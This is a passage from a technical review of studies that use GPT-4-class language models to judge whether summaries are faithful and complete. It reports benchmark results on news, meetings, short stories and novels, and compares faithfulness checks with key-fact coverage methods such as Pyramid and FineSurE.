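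The third benchmark, *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), uses 50 broadcast interviews from the MediaSum dataset and 50 city council meetings from the MeetingBank dataset, each 800 to 1,200 words long. For each conversation, a language model proposed three topics, and five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and four smaller open ones) wrote a summary about each topic. Professional linguistic annotators labelled each of the 3,966 summary sentences and explained every error they found. A summary counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is unfaithful.

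### GPT-4o on four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same judges on all three benchmarks and on FaithBench, a harder one. They used only part of each of the first three: the newest group of systems in AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth and the council meetings in TofuEval. Their prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no examples. The table gives the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o (snapshot not named) with each of three prompts.

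| Prompt | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, then a verdict on the whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| FACTS Grounding prompt, whole summary | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| RAGAS prompt, claim by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |

The reasoning-first prompt, which Luo and colleagues published in 2023, had the highest average, but the FACTS Grounding prompt did better on AggreFact and FaithBench. The prompt that did best on RAGTruth was the weakest of the three on FaithBench. A newer reasoning model, o3-mini, was no better overall, averaging 76.2% at its high-effort setting with the reasoning-first prompt.

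How useful a balanced accuracy of 85% is depends on how rare errors are. In RAGTruth, 74 of the 943 summaries written by gpt-4-0613 contained an error. A judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% would flag about 63 of those 74, but also about 130 of the 869 faithful summaries, so about two out of three flags would be false alarms.

Niu and colleagues found even more false alarms when they used GPT-4 Turbo (snapshot not named) as a judge. They prompted it to decide whether a text contained unsupported content and to identify the unsupported words. It flagged 97.6% of the unfaithful summaries (its recall), but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). Flagging every summary in the whole collection would give a precision of 30%, the share that are unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was even lower for identifying the unsupported words, as only 14.7% of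 the text it marked in summaries overlapped with what the annotators had marked.

GPT-4o did much better on the same benchmark, but the two studies used different models and different prompts, so they do not show whether the model or the prompt matters more. One plausible explanation for the difference is that asking for a list of errors makes the judge more likely to report some.

### Main and marginal topics

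Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues tested GPT-4 (snapshot not named) on TofuEval by asking it for a verdict on each sentence. They also had annotators separate each conversation's main topics from marginal ones, which are discussed only briefly. The table gives GPT-4's balanced accuracy for whole summaries, averaged over three runs.

| Source | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews (MediaSum) | 63.7% | 78.9% |
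| Council meetings (MeetingBank) | 74.7% | 83.1% |

For single sentences, the gap was wider: 64.9% against 80.2% for interviews and 67.5% against 90.3% for meetings.

The team suggests that GPT-4 scores lower on main topics because the errors there are different. When a conversation barely mentions a topic, most summarisers fill the gap with outside information, which is easy to detect because the names and events are missing from the source. On a main topic, the summariser has plenty of material and is more likely to distort something a speaker said. About three-quarters of the topics in TofuEval are main ones, and most users would ask about those, so the lower scores matter more in practice. On the main topics of interviews, GPT-4 did slightly worse than AlignScore, a small specialised checker that scored 65.5%.

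### FaithBench

FaithBench contains errors that automatic checkers find difficult. Bao and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI company Vectara, started from the company's public leaderboard, which already had summaries by dozens of language models. They chose ten models from eight families:

- GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Llama 3.1 in two sizes (70B and 8B)
- Gemini 1.5 Flash
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet
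- Qwen2.5-7B
- Phi-3-mini
- Command-R
- Mistral-7B

The team then looked for summaries that caused disagreement among five popular detectors, two of which were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo working as judges. They kept passages with at least seven such summaries out of ten, and removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of European sports. The published benchmark has 660 summaries of 66 passages, and the median passage length is 184 words.

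Eleven annotators marked suspect words in the summaries. Most of them were experts in detecting such errors, and half had published on the subject. They had three labels to choose from:

- *Unwanted* means a clear error that a reader would not accept. One passage mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album of the same name by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song is on the album.
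- *Benign* means an addition that world knowledge or common sense supports, such as calling *Finding Dory* a film when the passage names its director and writers but never says what it is.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether there is an error. An example is a train that was 2 hours and 45 minutes late in the source and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary.

Two or three people annotated each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was sometimes as low as 0, the level expected by chance. After the discussions, it was 0.679 for separating "unwanted" from "benign" or "consistent", so even experts often miss these errors when they work alone.

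The ten models' summaries had far more errors than those in RAGTruth. Unwanted errors appeared in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate, and in 74% of Command-R's, the highest. Some passages were designed to cause errors, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

The GPT-4 models scored little better than guessing as judges. Bao and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity, but both can be roughly estimated from the balanced accuracy, the macro-F1 and the share of summaries that count as unfaithful in their scoring, which is about two-thirds. Only one combination of sensitivity and specificity fits all three numbers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful summaries and the F1 for faithful ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

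| Judge (snapshot not named) | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 33.5% | 8% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 43.6% | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 40.8% | 17% | 96% |

The low scores therefore come from the judges passing almost everything, including about four out of five unfaithful summaries in the best case, and not from random verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo did the opposite on RAGTruth, flagging far too much.

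### Why FaithBench understates ordinary performance

The way the team selected the passages lowers the scores. Suppose that a judge is right about 90 of 100 summaries. All the other detectors are also right about 80 of those 90, so the researchers discard these 80 as too easy. The judge is right about only 10 of the remaining 20, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Bao and colleagues warn that the scores do not show how detectors would do on all summaries.

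The selection is especially unfair to GPT-4o because it was one of the five detectors, with a prompt from the same paper that the researchers later used to test it. When detectors disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the method favours passages on which GPT-4o made mistakes. But this is probably a small part of the explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had no role in the selection, and they scored about the same as GPT-4o. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, o3-mini, which also had no role in the selection, beat GPT-4o by only 0.8 points with the reasoning-first prompt and 2.9 points with the FACTS Grounding prompt. These summaries seem difficult for any judge of that period.

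The results still matter to anyone who relies on a judge for difficult cases. All the errors come from widely used models, and none were planted. A developer choosing between two good summarisers depends on these cases, because both systems avoid the obvious mistakes. A judge that passes four out of five unfaithful summaries would make both look nearly perfect.

### Two scores for GPT-4o on the same benchmark

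Bao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 56.3% for GPT-4o on FaithBench, and Tamber and colleagues report 62.5%. Both teams used the prompt by Luo and colleagues, which Tamber's team adapted slightly. The teams differed mainly in how they used the annotators' labels to decide the right answers.

| | Original scoring | Scoring by Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label of a summary | Worst label from any annotator | Worst label that a majority of annotators gave |
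| "Questionable" | Counts as unfaithful | Left out |
| "Benign" | Counts as faithful | Left out |
| Size of the benchmark | 66 passages, 660 summaries | 75 passages, 750 summaries |

Under the original rule, a summary counts as unfaithful if even one annotator found a phrase questionable. A judge that passes such a summary is marked wrong, although two other annotators may have passed it too. Tamber and colleagues removed 151 of the 750 summaries as questionable or benign, which left 396 with unwanted errors and 203 that were consistent.

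The same kind of estimate as before suggests that GPT-4o's specificity stayed at about 96% while its sensitivity rose from 17% to 29%. Dropping the ambiguous cases therefore made the judge look better, but it still passed about seven out of ten summaries with clear errors. Both scores are valid, but the first includes borderline errors and the second covers only errors that most annotators agreed on. Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistaken labels in FaithBench, so labelling mistakes may explain part of the remaining gap. Their own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article and does much better.

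### Short stories

Readers of fiction often have to infer what happened, and a late sentence can change the meaning of an early one, whereas news articles and meetings state most of their facts openly. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. Most of the stories are shorter than a page, and they are obscure enough that the models are unlikely to have seen summaries of them. Four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models (exact snapshots not named) wrote the summaries, three for each story.

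Three freelancers read the stories and labelled every sentence of the summaries. The researchers also labelled each summary, and three more freelancers did so after reading possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. Each group found real errors that the others had missed. The merged labels mark 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful. The researchers call 20 of these easy, because all three groups caught them, and the other 40 hard.

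The table shows how well GPT-4 (snapshot not named) matched the merged labels using three methods. In the claim-by-claim method, ChatGPT split the summary into claims and GPT-4 checked each one. A summary passed only if all its claims passed.

| Method | Easy cases flagged | Hard cases flagged | Faithful summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 25% | 81% | 57.8% |
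| Reasoning first | 20% | 2.5% | 97% | 52.8% |
| Claim by claim | 70% | 52.5% | 72% | 65.3% |

With the reasoning-first prompt, GPT-4 flagged just one of the 40 hard cases. Even its best method missed six of the 20 easy ones, which every group of human readers caught.

This ranking of the methods is the reverse of GPT-4o's average ranking on the four earlier benchmarks, where reasoning first was best and claim-by-claim checking was worst. Many of the hard story errors are small details, such as a pronoun or who performed an action, which a judge can easily overlook when assessing a whole paragraph. Checking each claim makes the judge examine every detail, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a judge passes 97% of faithful claims and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 74% of faithful ten-claim summaries (0.97¹⁰). On summaries with few subtle errors, the added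 false alarms may outweigh the additional errors caught.

With 96 summaries, all these percentages are uncertain by several points, but the difference between 2.5% and 52.5% of the hard cases is much too large to be due to chance.

### Whole novels

Checking a summary of a novel is expensive because someone has to read the novel. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided most of that cost by hiring 14 people who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure. The team bought electronic copies of 26 of these books, choosing only books published in 2023 or 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The books average 121,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

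Five models summarised each book: gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-0125-preview, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and added reasons and quotations from the book. They earned $200 for labelling the five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. Readers labelled as faithful 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 78% of those from each of the two GPT-4 models' summaries.

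To test the judges, Kim and colleagues used seven of the shorter books, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They gave the judge one claim at a time with different amounts of evidence. The table shows F1 for the unfaithful claims, where 1 is perfect. They do not name the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot they used as a judge.

| Judge and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.167 |
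| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by keyword search | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by the human reader | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the whole book | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, the whole book | 0.582 |

Without the book, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than flagging every claim, which would give an F1 of 0.174. With the whole book, its overall F1 was still low, at 0.386, and even that may be slightly too high. Its F1 was 0.440 on claims from Mixtral, 0.357 on claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 0.230 on claims from each of the other three summarisers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall score unless most of the unfaithful claims came from Mixtral.

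The quotations chosen by readers helped less than the whole book, although the readers had picked them as evidence for or against the exact claim. A short quotation often makes sense only to someone who knows the rest of the story. One reader said that claims about the whole book, such as those about writing style, would need the entire book as a citation. This is a problem for any system that saves money by showing the judge only a few retrieved passages.

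### Newer judges

Judges have improved since these tests. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several OpenAI models on AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval, giving each judge a document and one claim. The scores are macro-F1, calculated after other researchers had removed ambiguous and wrong labels, so they are not comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

| Judge | AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | AggreFact, XSum | RAGTruth | TofuEval, interviews | TofuEval, meetings |
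|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 79.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored 25.6 points higher than GPT-4o on CNN/DailyMail summaries and 13.9 points higher on interviews. On council meetings, it scored only 2.9 points higher than GPT-4o, and lower than GPT-4.1. On XSum, GPT-5.2 scored 2.2 points lower than GPT-4o.

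The XSum result may reflect the quality of the labels more than that of the judges. Of the 100 summaries with conflicting labels in AggreFact, 98 were in both FRANK and a dataset made up entirely of XSum summaries. If annotators disagree this often about what counts as an error in XSum, a better judge will not necessarily get a better score. Cleaning the labels should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

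Smaller models that anyone can download have also become usable judges. For *Averaging Bias*, a study from August 2026, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four benchmarks, two of them parts of AggreFact. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. However, if nearly all the sentences in a benchmark are faithful, a judge that passed every sentence could have a similar disagreement rate.

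### Errors that judges miss

Detection rates differ greatly between types of error, which a single score does not show. Niu and colleagues divided the errors in RAGTruth into evident ones, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, and subtle ones, such as a word with a different implication or an inferred feeling. All the detectors they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, found evident errors more often than subtle ones.

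Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues give a more detailed picture. The judges in TofuEval were fairly good at noticing information that was entirely absent from the source, although GPT-3.5 Turbo still missed half of these cases. They did worse on errors that reuse material from the source, such as the following:

| Type of error | Summary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The current fleet is over budget | The planned replacement fleet is over budget |
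| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | One speaker holds this opinion |
| Faulty reasoning | Three carmakers will cut 300,000 jobs | The three figures add up to 100,000 |
| Wrong tense or modality | A judge has allowed students to graduate | The ruling could allow them to graduate |
| Shifted meaning | A trial will begin on Monday | The trial will resume on Monday |

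In each case, nearly every word of the summary has a match in the source, and the error is in how the words relate to each other. GPT-4 found fewer errors of every type than the specialised checkers, but it had higher balanced accuracy in most of the tests, which means it raised fewer false alarms.

In fiction, the evidence for or against a claim is often spread over many pages. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 unfaithful claims about novels and found that 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship and 32% concerned events. While 37% contradicted a direct statement in the book, 50% required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business. A reader rejected this because the father bribes people to get his son his dream job.

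Relationships between characters cause similar trouble for other judges. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports that judges that verify facts without first identifying these relationships often disagree with human readers. Kim and colleagues found that 13% of the mistakes made by Claude 3 Opus, their best judge, came from confusing characters. Another 23% involved information outside the story, and 21% involved judgements that depend on common sense.

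*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), a follow-up study of the StorySumm summaries, argues that a yes/no label does not suit claims whose wording is ambiguous or interpretive, because some have no clear right answer. Its title refers to a film that ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top will fall. If a summary says that the top is about to fall, readers will disagree about whether that is faithful. The study proposes having a language model rewrite such claims to remove the ambiguity, and treating the size of the change as a sign of how flawed the claim was. Summaries written by people also contained ambiguous claims, so better summarisers would not eliminate the problem.

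## Coverage scored against lists of key facts

A judge can check faithfulness with only the source and the summary, but checking coverage first requires deciding what matters in the source, usually by writing a list of key facts. GPT-4 Turbo matches summaries to such lists about as consistently as crowd workers do, but there is much less evidence that any GPT-4 model can choose the key facts.

### The Pyramid method and its successors

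Key-fact scoring began with human annotators. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004, and Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, later described it at greater length. They start from the observation that people who summarise the same text choose different content, and that their summaries can still be equally good. The method uses this variation to measure importance:

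1. Several people each write a summary of the source.
2. Annotators break these reference summaries into short content units and merge the units that mean the same thing.
3. Each unit gets a weight, which is the number of reference summaries that contain it.
4. Annotators mark which units appear in a new summary, add up their weights and normalise the total.

Suppose four people summarise the Tarnley Bridge item. All four mention the closure, three mention the cracks, two mention the eight months of repairs, two mention the buses and one mentions the 12,000 vehicles a day. The weights add up to 12. Summary B from the first section includes the closure, the cracks and the buses, so it gets 9 of the 12 points, or 75%. Summary A, which includes only the traffic figure from this list, gets 1 point, or 8%. If all five units counted equally, the scores would be 60% and 20%.

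The method is expensive because it requires several reference summaries and trained annotators. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) proposes a cheaper version in which crowd workers extract the units and nobody merges or weights them. The cheaper version's scores correlated better with the original method's scores than a common kind of overall rating did.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) adapted this version to create REALSumm, the dataset behind most of the GPT-4 results below. It contains summaries from 25 systems, 14 abstractive and 11 that copy sentences from the article, for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The researchers wrote the units themselves, about 10.5 per article on average, and limited each unit to two or three entities. They could not weight the units because each article has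 only one reference summary. Four crowd workers then marked which units a reader could infer from each summary. After the researchers removed the worker who disagreed most with the others on each article, agreement between the workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66.

One of the articles reports a football match, and its reference summary yields 13 units. Four come from the first sentence, which states that Bayern Munich beat Porto 6–1 in the Champions League on Tuesday. A summary by the model BART contains seven of the 13, including those four, so it scores 54%. The six it misses include Bayern's place in the semi-finals. The workers also accepted "Bayern Munich progressed in the competition", although BART's summary mentions only the win and the celebrations, so even a yes/no question about a single fact can require interpretation.

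Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, refined the procedure further. Their atomic content units are facts that need no further splitting to be clear. For each sentence of the reference, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each additional fact, with just enough context to make sense. Crowd workers who matched the units to summaries agreed with an alpha of about 0.75. A summary's basic score is the number of matched units divided by the total.

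Longer summaries have more room for units, so the team also calculated a score with a length penalty. When a summary of |*s*| words was longer than its reference of |*r*| words, they multiplied its score by *e* to the power of (1 − |*s*|/|*r*|)/α. They chose the constant α so that the final score no longer correlated with length. The system GSum wrote summaries averaging 78 words, compared with 55 for the references. GSum's summaries covered 44.5% of the units and scored 34.9% after the penalty.

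People can agree closely on whether a summary contains a given fact without agreeing on which facts are important. The team also asked annotators to rate summaries directly against the article, without a reference. The correlation between these ratings and the reference-based ones was close to zero. The direct ratings correlated strongly with how much the annotators liked a summary regardless of the article, and they tended to like longer summaries. A fixed list of facts removes the influence of these preferences, but it lets the writer of the reference alone decide what matters.

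### How FineSurE calculates its three scores

FineSurE, the method by Song and colleagues that also performed well on the faithfulness labels in FRANK, automates this procedure with a language model. It has four steps:

1. A person supplies a list of key facts. If no list is available, the model extracts up to 16 facts from a reference summary.
2. The model reads the source and the summary, and labels each summary sentence as correct or as containing a type of error.
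3. In a separate prompt, the model reads the key facts and the summary. For each fact, it answers whether a reader can infer the fact from the summary and, if so, gives the numbers of the relevant sentences.
4. A program turns the answers into three percentages.

Let *S* be the set of summary sentences, *S*<sub>fact</sub> the sentences labelled correct and *K* the list of key facts. Let *E* be the set of matches, where (*k*, *s*) means that key fact *k* matches sentence *s*. The formulas are:

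- Faithfulness = |*S*<sub>fact</sub>| / |*S*|
- Completeness = |{*k* : (*k*, *s*) ∈ *E*}| / |*K*|
- Conciseness = |{*s* : (*k*, *s*) ∈ *E*}| / |*S*|

Conciseness is the share of sentences that contain at least one key fact. The example in the paper has a summary with three sentences and a list of four key facts. One sentence is factually correct, three key facts match the summary, and two sentences match a key fact. Here is a summary of the Tarnley item with the same counts, using the four key facts from the first section:

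| Summary sentence | Correct? | Key facts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnley Bridge closed on Monday because of cracks. | Yes | The closure; the cracks |
| Buses will use the Mill Road crossing for six months. | No | The bus route |
| The council will charge a toll when the bridge reopens. | No | None |

Faithfulness is 1/3, or 33%. Completeness is 3/4, or 75%, because only the eight months of repairs are missing. Conciseness is 2/3, or 67%.

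The second sentence counts towards completeness despite giving the wrong duration, because the matching prompt does not include the source and the judge cannot detect the error at that step. A completeness score is therefore useful only alongside a faithfulness score. Another weakness is that the conciseness score counts a long, rambling sentence in full if it contains a single key fact.

Song and colleagues also tested different prompts with the open model Llama3-70B. Asking for a reason before each answer lowered the correlation with human completeness scores by about 0.1, so in their final matching prompt they ask only for the answers.

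### Results on REALSumm

The team compared FineSurE with G-Eval, the holistic method from the earlier section on news summaries, by correlating each method's scores with the share of key facts that the crowd workers had found. The judge was again GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview). The table gives the Pearson correlation for single summaries and the rank correlation for the 25 systems.

| Method | Single summaries | Ranking of systems |
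|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (no judge) | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| G-Eval, original coherence prompt | 0.314 | 0.908 |
| G-Eval, prompt rewritten for completeness | 0.301 | 0.756 |
| G-Eval, rewritten prompt with human key facts | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| FineSurE, machine-written key facts | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.688 | 0.949 |

Key facts reached a correlation of 0.688, compared with 0.314 for G-Eval. G-Eval has no completeness score, so the team used its coherence score, which concerns how well a summary is organised. They then wrote a completeness prompt to make the test fairer, but the correlation was no higher, at 0.301.

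Adding the list of key facts to that prompt raised the correlation to 0.546, with GPT-4 Turbo still giving a single score from 1 to 5. Matching each fact separately raised it further, to 0.688. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving GPT-4 Turbo the key facts, and a smaller part from checking them one by one.

ROUGE-1 did better on single summaries than GPT-4 Turbo did without a list of key facts. ROUGE-1 had an advantage because it compares the summary with the reference, which is also the source of the key facts. GPT-4 Turbo was given the article but not the reference, so it had to infer which parts the reference writer had chosen. Its low correlation may therefore mean that its ratings differed from one writer's view of what was important, and is weak evidence about whether the model can detect that a particular fact is missing.

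The result for machine-written key facts has a similar limitation, because GPT-4 Turbo extracted those facts from the human-written reference, not from the article. The correlation of 0.571 shows that the model can split an existing summary into facts reasonably well, but a person had already chosen what that summary would include.

Song and colleagues calculated one correlation over the summaries of all 100 articles. For some articles, the reference may contain facts that almost every system leaves out. A judge with the list will correctly give all those summaries low scores, while a judge without it has no basis for doing so. This part of the list's advantage would not help a developer choose between two summaries of the same article.

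On individual facts, GPT-4 Turbo's yes/no answers had an alpha of 0.65 with the human labels, almost the same as the 0.66 among the crowd workers. This comparison slightly favors the model because its answers were checked against a majority vote, which is more reliable than a single worker. In one example from the paper, a summary of a crime report contained eight of ten key facts according to people and seven according to FineSurE, but G-Eval gave it only 2 out of 5 for completeness.

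The method does not depend on GPT-4 as the judge. With human key facts, the correlation was 0.691 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, 0.755 for Llama3-70B, and only 0.509 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures exclude answers in the wrong format, which were rare for the GPT-4 models but made up about 8% of Llama3-70B's answers and a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

The choice of method mattered much less for ranking whole systems, where even the coherence prompt had a correlation of 0.908. But, as on SummEval, systems of similar quality are harder to compare. When two systems differ by only one or two points of ROUGE-1 recall, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* estimates that a study with human content units would detect a real difference about 20% of the time with 100 articles and about 50% of the time with 500. A high correlation over 25 systems doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo can separate such pairs.

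Song and colleagues also ran both methods three times and measured how well the summary scores from the three runs agreed.

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| FineSurE | 0.921 | 0.853 | 0.908 |

The scores changed between runs even with the temperature set to zero. FineSurE was more stable, especially for conciseness. It uses key facts written by humans by default, so these figures probably exclude the variation that would arise if GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a new list for each run.

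### Agreement in nine domains

Most of this evidence concerns short news articles. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested judges on a wider range of texts. They took 25 texts from each of nine domains, some over 10,000 words long, and had nine language models summarise each one. They chose texts on which an automatic check had found an error in at least one model's summary.

The team instead had GPT-4 Turbo propose a list of key facts for each source text, and three other models voted to remove some of them. Human annotators then checked whether each remaining fact was correct, relevant and significant, and kept 2,509 of 2,673 (94%). They could not add facts that the models had overlooked.

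The judge was GPT-4 Turbo (snapshot not named), using G-Eval prompts that the team adapted to the benchmark. The first two columns of figures show its Pearson correlation with the human scores for faithfulness and completeness. The last shows the agreement (alpha) among the human annotators in matching key facts to sentences.

| Domain | Faithfulness | Completeness | Human agreement on matching |
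|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Lifestyle advice | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Daily conversation | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Booking conversations | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Government reports | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Medical literature | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Science fiction | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Interviews | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Meetings | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The last five domains have the longer texts. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people on completeness was no lower there than on short texts, although the annotators agreed less with each other there. It did worst on booking conversations, which are short. Science fiction had the highest correlation for completeness but the lowest for faithfulness, so a good result for one did not guarantee a good result for the other.

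Except for booking conversations, these completeness figures are much higher than the 0.30 on REALSumm, where GPT-4 Turbo also had a prompt written for completeness. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo helped choose the key facts. If it favours the same content when listing key facts and when judging summaries, its scores will agree with labels based on those lists. It was also one of the nine summarisers, and its summaries had the highest average completeness, at 66.3%, perhaps partly for the same reason. The large differences in quality among the nine summarisers may also have made a high correlation easier to achieve.

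Conciseness was harder to judge. With the adapted prompts, the correlation never exceeded 0.49, and it was only 0.11 for news and 0.02 for booking conversations.

The prompt mattered a great deal for faithfulness in some domains. On medical literature, the original G-Eval prompt, which asks for one rating of the whole summary, had a correlation of −0.14 with the human scores, while the adapted prompt, which checks each sentence, had a correlation of 0.55. Checking even smaller pieces did not help, and a list of facts that contains errors can be worse than no list. FActScore, which splits the summary into single claims before checking them, had correlations between −0.13 and 0.10 using the same judge. Lee and colleagues found that it often produced overlapping or factually wrong claims, which caused further mistakes in the checks.

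### Long meetings

In *CREAM*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about meetings. On the short news articles in REALSumm, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 ranked systems much as people did, with a correlation of 0.95 when it used human key facts. For QMSum, a dataset of meetings averaging 557 speaking turns, the team compared lists of up to 16 key facts from human-written summaries with lists that GPT models wrote from the transcripts. The table gives the completeness scores for summaries by three models. "GPT-4 Turbo" here is gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09.

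| Summaries by | Facts from human summaries, judged by GPT-4o | Facts from transcripts, judged by GPT-4o | Facts from transcripts, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9% | 88.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

All three models' summaries missed a substantial share of the key facts taken from human summaries, but seemed almost complete when the judge wrote its own list. The models probably tend to select the same content when they list key facts as when they summarise, so the list rarely includes anything that the summary omits. The lists were also very short for such long meetings. When the team allowed up to 100 facts for one meeting, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an average of 12 and GPT-4o about 22.

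The inflated scores are a serious problem for anyone measuring how much a summary has missed. The other evidence in the study is weaker. Gong and colleagues report a "weak correlation" of 0.5 with "gold standard human scores", but GPT-4o itself produced those scores by matching facts from human summaries, so no person rated the summaries. With only three summarisers, a rank correlation of 0.5 means that one neighbouring pair has swapped places, in this case GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are less than two points apart on either list.

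When Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier result on FRANK, they measured a balanced accuracy of 61.5% for single sentences with GPT-4o. Song and colleagues had reported 91.8% with the same snapshot. Gong and colleagues state that they followed the same prompts, so the set-ups may have differed in some other way.

Their own method, CREAM, does not use the transcript. GPT-4o reads two summaries of the same meeting, makes a single list of their key facts and counts how many each summary contains. The winner of each comparison gains points under the Elo rating system used in chess. CREAM ranked the three models in the same order as the facts from human summaries did, but a random order would do so one time in six. CREAM also cannot detect a fact that both summaries leave out.

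*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a more recent study, found that a fact-level language-model judge can match facts well in meeting summaries. Two people checked 741 of the judge's answers on summaries of 30 meetings. Roughly half of the answers were positive and half negative, so an annotator who always gave the same answer would have agreed with the judge only about half the time. On completeness, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the two people was 0.76 and 0.71, about as high as between the people themselves. Kappa was lower on conciseness (0.63 with both) and faithfulness (0.62 and 0.57).

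The two studies are compatible. The high kappa measures agreement on whether a summary contains a given fact, while the inflated scores on QMSum came from letting the judge choose which facts to ask about.

### Missing and irrelevant information

A reader with a particular question has a clearer idea of what a summary should include. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* to create InstruSum, a dataset of 100 pairs of a BBC news article and an instruction, such as a request to summarise the history of a gold mine in bullet points. Each pair has five summaries, four written by OpenAI models and one edited by a person. Annotators ranked them separately for missing information and for irrelevant information.

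The judges had no list of key facts, so they had to work out from the instruction what was important. The table gives Kendall's tau between their verdicts and the human rankings for single articles.

| Judge and request | Missing information | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314, score for each summary | 0.233 | 0.057 |
| gpt-4-0314, comparison of two summaries | 0.440 | 0.208 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview, score for each summary | 0.085 | 0.242 |
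| gpt-4-1106-preview, comparison of two summaries | 0.443 | 0.332 |

Both judges detected missing information much better when they compared two summaries. This makes sense because the judge can see that a fact in one summary is absent from the other. With a single summary, the judge has to find the omission without a comparison, and GPT-4 has done no better than chance at this in experiments with planted omissions. When both judges were asked to rank all five summaries at once, their correlations for missing information were close to zero.

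People also found these judgements difficult. When annotators compared two summaries, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 for missing information and 0.26 for irrelevant information, so even a perfect judge could not have agreed closely with every annotator.

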